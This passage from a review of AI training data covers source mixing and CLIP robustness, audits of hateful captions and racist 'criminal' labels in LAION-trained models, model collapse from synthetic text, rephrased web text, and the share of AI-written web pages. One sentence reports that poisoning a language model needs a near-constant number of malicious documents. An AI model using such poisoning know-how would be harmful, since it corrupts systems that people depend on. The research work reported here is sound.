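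Two other results are reasons to trust the ranking less. A recurrent neural network for hospital 443 improved slightly even with data from the three most distant hospitals, perhaps because neural networks gain more from extra data. Average improvements also did not always extend to every patient group. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group at hospital 443 from 58% to 83%, but lowered it at hospital 199 from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples.

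### Mixing captioned images from different websites

Web data has the same problem on a larger scale, because websites differ in the kinds of pictures they have and how they caption them. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on captioned images from six sources: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web. One of these two collections was LAION, an open set of image-caption pairs from Common Crawl.

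When accuracy on a related test, such as sketches of the same objects or photographs from odd angles, was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, models trained on the same source fell along a line. More data or longer training moved them up that line. A steeper line means that a model loses less accuracy when the pictures change. No source had the best line on every test. Shutterstock was best for sketches and Reddit for odd angles.

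On each test, training on a mixture of the two sources gave a less robust model than training on the better source alone. A mixture of 7.5 million Flickr pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs gave a line between those of the two sources, as did all 30 million pairs together. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a task with two categories, in which each data source and each test has a direction, like an arrow. A classifier does well on a test if its training data points in nearly the same direction. If the two tests are equally noisy, the slope of the line is

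cos(angle between source and sketches) / cos(angle between source and photographs).

Suppose that photographs point at 0° and sketches at 60°. A source at 20° has a slope of cos 40° / cos 20° = 0.82, and a source at 0° has a slope of 0.50. Mixing them equally gives an average direction of 10° and a slope of 0.65. The slope relates accuracy on sketches to accuracy on photographs, with both converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. Models that get 84% of the photographs right would therefore get 79% of the sketches right with the better source, 69% with the worse and 74% with the mixture.

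The word "dilution" can mislead because the slope doesn't measure how far up the line a model gets. A model trained on 30 million mixed pairs may well be more accurate than one trained on 15 million pairs from the better source, on sketches as well as photographs. The finding is that the extra pairs add less robustness than an equal number from the better source would have. Most of the training sets had at most 15 million pairs, although Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that the lines stay the same at 400 million.

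They also found a way to preview a mixture that takes little compute. If one trains a model on each source separately and averages the models' outputs, the combination falls on the same line as a single model trained on the pooled data. A developer who already has a model can therefore judge a new source by training only on that source.

### Hateful captions in a larger LAION set

The LAION project released a set of 400 million image-text pairs and later one with more than 2 billion pairs in English. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger. The study ran the captions through pysentimiento, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular group, and flagged every caption that scored above 0.5 on any of the three.

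The share of flagged captions was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B, an increase of about 15%. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious 12%, which compares the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other. The larger set also has almost six times as many pairs, so the number of flagged captions grew from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the larger set had the higher rate at every cut-off that Birhane and colleagues tried. The program's mistakes are a more serious weakness. It scored a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants 0.90 for hatefulness. If it wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, these errors would make up two-thirds of the flagged captions in the smaller set. The comparison would still hold if the error rate were the same in both sets, but the audit used only one program, and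 Birhane and colleagues recommend repeating it with others.

It is also doubtful that size caused the increase. LAION kept an image-caption pair only if a CLIP model scored the match above a threshold, which it lowered from 0.30 for the smaller set to 0.28 for the larger. Birhane and colleagues mention the lower threshold as a possible explanation. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of a larger crawl from that of a looser filter, although building a larger set often requires loosening the filter.

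### Racist labels and the size of the model

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the audit, also covers models trained on the two sets. The test used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. For each portrait, the model chose the best of eight descriptions: "human being", "criminal", "thief", "suspicious person", "animal" and three kinds of ape. All but "human being" came from OpenAI's test of the original CLIP. The table compares two versions of ViT-L/14, a vision transformer with 428 million parameters.

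| Result | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-1 accuracy | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| All portraits labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have preferred the second model.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended the test to 14 models and found that the direction of the change depended on the size of the model. With ViT-L/14, the larger data set raised the rate of "criminal" labels by 65 points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. With the smaller ViT-B models it lowered the rate by 20 and 47 points. (The paper gives these changes as percentages, but the rise from 14% to 77% in the earlier test suggests that they are percentage points.)

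The evidence about large models is limited, because only three of the designs came in versions trained on both data sets and only one of those was large. The LAION-2B version of that large model also trained for longer. Its file name indicates 32 billion training examples, counting repeats, while 32 epochs on LAION-400M come to about 13 billion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size and the number of epochs probably influenced the results, and that a different choice of labels, sentence template or model could reverse them. They argue that they made the most standard choice at every step and still found a harmful change.

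Other audits also found more bias with more data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites a study in which the gender skew of open CLIP models doubled when the training data changed from LAION-400M to the larger LAION-2B. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on larger datasets had biases about people's faces more like those of humans.

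In the broadest comparison, however, models trained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models on two tasks with built-in false clues. On CelebA, a model has to recognise blond hair, and the worst-served group is usually blond men. On UrbanCars, it has to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, may suggest the wrong answer. The rank correlation between worst-group accuracy and the amount of training data was 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. For the number of parameters, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.05.

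These averages from the study cover whichever models happened to use each training set:

| Training set | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 67.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| CommonPool-1B (unfiltered) | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| DataComp-1B (filtered) | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
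| DFNDR-2B (filtered) | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

Between the two LAION sets, worst-group accuracy changed by no more than three points, rising on one task and falling on the other. These small changes make it unlikely that LAION-2B strengthened false clues in general. They don't contradict the face audits, because classifying hair colour or car types is very different from labelling someone a criminal.

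Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap on UrbanCars between DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B to curation alone, but the two averages come from different model designs, which may explain part of the gap. CommonPool-1B and DataComp-1B have the same source and size, so they allow a closer comparison. Filtering raised the CelebA score by 28 points and left the UrbanCars score unchanged, which shows that it can remove one false clue and miss another.

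The study also shows that results from a single model prove little. Four transformers of increasing size, all trained on LAION-2B, had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. Since accuracy varied this much between neighbouring sizes, the difference between ViT-L and ViT-B in the face audit could partly be chance.

Adding clean data may not protect a model against sabotage either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of malicious documents needed to affect a language model stayed nearly constant as its training data grew.

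## Text written by models in the training data

Larger web crawls now also collect text written by language models, because people publish it online. Developers also generate such synthetic text on purpose to use as training data. A widely reported 2024 paper warned that models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. In the same period, developers improved their models by training them on web pages that other models had rewritten. Whether synthetic text helps or harms a model depends largely on whether human text stays in the process.

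### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) begins with a model that learns perfectly, so the probability that it writes about a subject matches that subject's frequency in its training data. Even this model loses information, because it writes a limited number of documents and some subjects may be missing from them by chance.

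Suppose that 3 documents in a collection of 10,000 describe a rare disease. A model trained on the collection writes 10,000 documents of its own, and a new model trains only on those. If the first model describes the disease at the original rate, an average of 3 of its documents will cover it, but there is a 5% chance (0.9997^10,000) that none will. If only one does, there is a 37% chance that none of the next model's 10,000 documents will. Once no documents describe the disease, later models trained only on their predecessors' output cannot learn about it.

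| Documents on the subject at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The average number of documents on the disease stays at 3 in every generation, because the subject becomes more common in the cases where it survives, averaging about 7 documents after ten generations. The loss in the other cases therefore doesn't show up in the overall average. If each new model also trained on the original 10,000 documents, the subject could not vanish from the training data.

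Real models add errors of their own. A network may be unable to represent its training data exactly, or training may stop short of the best fit, and the next generation of models learns the resulting mistakes. Text generators also usually favour likely words, so rare subjects should disappear faster than in the table.

### Nine generations of a small model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave it 64-token passages from those articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, until it had produced a new data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that data set and used it to generate another, continuing for up to nine generations. They ran each experiment five times.

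Perplexity on real articles was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text. For the later generations, the paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise from 20 to 28, which does not fit the starting value of 34, or a rise of 20 to 28 points, which would give 54 to 62. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) estimate from a chart in an earlier version of the paper that the later models' perplexity was 12.5% to 50% higher than the first model's. From a start of 34, that is a perplexity of 38 to 51, or a rise in loss of 0.12 to 0.41. They also point out that perplexity rose at first, then fell somewhat and levelled off.

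The text got much worse over successive generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model kept writing about churches but muddled the dates. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled.

In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. The severe decline came from the version in which each model trained only on its predecessor's output, and from an experiment that used a very small model and a few million tokens.

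### Adding synthetic text to the real text

Developers rarely throw away their old training text. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens, about a tenth as many as it used for Llama 3. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared adding to the training data with replacing it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of very simple stories. Each generation of models wrote a new set of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it.

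The loss rose with every generation when new text replaced old, but stayed level or fell at every model size when the text accumulated. Accumulation also gave the models more text and more training steps, so the researchers tested a growing data set that was entirely synthetic. The loss still rose, though more slowly than with replacement, which suggests that accumulation worked because the original stories stayed in the data.

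They explain the difference using the regression from the earlier discussion of double descent, with more samples than coefficients. If E₁ is the first model's error, the error after n generations is E₁ × n if each data set replaces the last, and E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the data accumulate. That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The i-th generation contributes 1/i of the accumulated data, so its random errors are scaled by 1/i and their squares by 1/i². If the data set grows but is purely synthetic, the terms are 1/i, and their sum grows without limit.

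| Generation | Data replaced | Synthetic only, growing | Real and synthetic accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

(The figures are multiples of E₁.)

The error stays bounded, but the extra data doesn't reduce it. By the tenth generation, the accumulated set is ten times its original size and the error is 55% higher. Ten times as many real samples would have cut the error to about a tenth of its original value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a later study in which accumulation also produced a worse final model than real data alone.

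The experiments also leave open whether rare cases are preserved. In a test on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the damage but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer in details such as glasses. In the language test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so these had little of the variety of human writing to begin with.

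### Why a small synthetic share can stop further gains

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether the error keeps falling as the data grow, if a fixed share p of the data is synthetic. In the same kind of regression, when there are many more samples than coefficients, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where d is the number of coefficients, σ² the noise variance and n the total number of samples, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data departs from the true one. The first term shrinks as n grows and the second does not, so the synthetic share creates an error floor. The next table uses d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, which Dohmatob and colleagues count as very low quality. The errors are in thousandths.

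| Samples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 21.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10.1 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10.0 |

With 10% synthetic data, adding samples beyond 100,000 barely improves the model. According to the paper's abstract, even 1% can cause collapse. This is true with enough data, but the error floor at 1% is a hundred times lower than at 10%, and in this example it matters only from about a million samples, or 10,000 per coefficient. Giving synthetic samples less weight does not remove the problem. As the data grow, the best weight for them approaches zero.

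Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, mixing in stories that another GPT-2 model had written. Moderate shares of synthetic text slowed the fall in loss. The loss did not level off in these runs, though the researchers expect that it eventually would.

The two papers differ in what they assume about the errors in synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume the errors are random. They arise because the first model saw a limited number of noisy samples, and they would shrink towards zero if that model had more real data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a systematic departure from the truth, c², and a synthetic share of the data, p, neither of which shrinks as the data set grows. Better generators that reduced c², or filters that reduced p, would lower the error floor.

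The results are compatible, because error can stay bounded over the generations and still stop improving with more data. Much of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called that collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic forms of collapse unlikely in practice, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

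### Several models instead of one

Text on the web comes from many models, and text from one might offset the mistakes of another. Hodel and West (December 2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided 800,000 tokens from the same Wikipedia collection among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written, then divided it equally among them again. The total amount of text was the same for every group.

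The single model did best only for the first three rounds at most with OPT-125m, and the first two with GPT-2. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest perplexity. The sixteen models started badly because each had only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved over time. With 350-million-parameter models, the single model collapsed more sharply, and the best group size over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real articles in each round helped the single model most, but larger groups still did better in later rounds.

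Hodel and West suggest that text which holds nothing new for the model that wrote it may still be informative to another model. They also discuss a second possible reason, that a model in a large group trains on less text per round, so bad text does it less harm. They report that no single factor they checked, including the amount of training data, explains the whole difference.

It is hard to say how diverse the real web is. Hodel and West cite research showing that today's large models write broadly similar text, so a web filled by several companies' models may resemble the single-model case more than one would expect from the number of companies.

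### Synthetic text that developers order

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of deliberately producing synthetic text. A model can write new material from a prompt, which is called the textbook style, or it can rephrase an existing document. The textbook style attracted attention in 2023 with phi-1, a small programming model that Microsoft trained partly on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. TinyStories, from the same year, showed that models with fewer than 10 million parameters could learn to write coherent, simple English.

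Rephrasing existing pages is less likely to cause model collapse because the facts come from the original page and the model mainly supplies the wording. For example, a page about a rare disease becomes a clearer page about the same disease. Developers also choose which pages to rewrite, whereas a web crawl collects synthetic text without sorting it.

*From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of ELMOD, a German language model with 2.7 billion parameters, used the open model Qwen3-8B to rewrite about 84 billion tokens of web text rated low for educational value. Qwen3-8B rewrote each document as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on pages that were highly rated from the start, and clearly better than models trained on low-rated text. This is a considerable gain for German, which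 has less good text than English.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model improved by 16.6% after training on 840 million tokens of its own rephrasings of source documents. Models also trained on their own output in the loop that produced collapse, but here the content came from the source documents.

A rewriting model may need a basic level of competence, beyond which a better one adds little. In the same 2026 paper, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was too weak to produce useful rephrasings, and stronger models gained more from training on good rephrasings. *BeyondWeb* (2025), however, reports that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of the resulting data.

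It is worth testing a recipe for synthetic data before using it on a whole corpus. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varies the prompt, the rewriting model, the source pages and the text mixed in with the result to find which matter. The best combination produced FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset more than a third the size of FineWeb-Edu. The *BeyondWeb* method contributed to a 7-trillion-token corpus for a commercial model. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe that uses only synthetic data.

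Rewriting can also lose content. ELMOD's rewritten text was 13% shorter than the original, and its developers think the model left out repetitive, colloquial and non-educational passages. That probably helps on tests of school knowledge, but those scores would hardly reflect the loss of everyday German. Keeping the original pages in the mixture is an easy safeguard, and the collapse experiments support it.

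### How much of the web models have written

Estimates of how much online text is written by AI range from a tenth of web pages to half of new articles, partly because researchers count different things. In the largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They corrected for the programs' errors, using pages from before 2022 to measure false alarms. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used one of the same programs on 490,000 English pages, without such a correction. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite counted newly published articles.

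| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026, mainly AI-written | 49.9% |

A crawl contains many old pages, so its share of AI text lags behind the share among new pages. That does not explain why two studies of English pages from the summer of 2026 found shares of 10% and 33%. Missed AI text explains little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues measured a detection rate of 72.5% for fully AI-written English text. If the program in the Pew study, which found 10%, caught AI pages at that rate and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, the true share would be (10 − 1)/(72.5 − 1), or about 13%.

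How the studies prepared the pages and where they set the cut-off for flagging them probably matter more. According to its published methodology, the Pew Research Center used Common Crawl's ready-made text, which includes menus and notices, whereas Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters. Their program also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in the Pew study, which suggests that they set a looser cut-off. The correction should remove most of those false alarms, but a looser cut-off also catches more lightly edited pages.

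Both studies found that AI text is spreading and is unevenly distributed. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since. In August 2026 it was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was 11.6% among the sites with the most links from other important sites and 27.5% among the least connected. The less connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, account for nearly four-fifths of the increase. They are also likely places to find subjects that appear nowhere else, so AI text may be growing fastest where the web's rare material is.

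Bestvater and colleagues found that, among web pages published since ChatGPT's release, dashes appear about twice as often as in 2023, and comparisons like "it's not just X, it's Y" appear nearly three times as often. Persistent habits like these are closer to the systematic error that Dohmatob and colleagues assume than to random noise.

There is no evidence so far that AI-written text in training data has made models worse. In the September experiment on corpora from 2019 to 2025, newer text generally trained better small models, and the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models fell in 2026. Neither result isolates the effect of AI-written text, because better filtering could have outweighed any damage. A direct test would be to train the same model on a recent crawl with and without AI-written pages.

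Such a test requires reliable detection, and so would a filter. The open program that both studies used caught only 36% of machine-written text in languages other than English and wrongly flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022. A commercial version caught 71% of the same non-English text, but its developer charges by the word, which would be expensive for trillions of tokens. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers who collected text before models wrote much of the web have a lasting advantage. Common Crawl's older snapshots reduce that advantage because they are open to everyone, but they contain nothing about later events.
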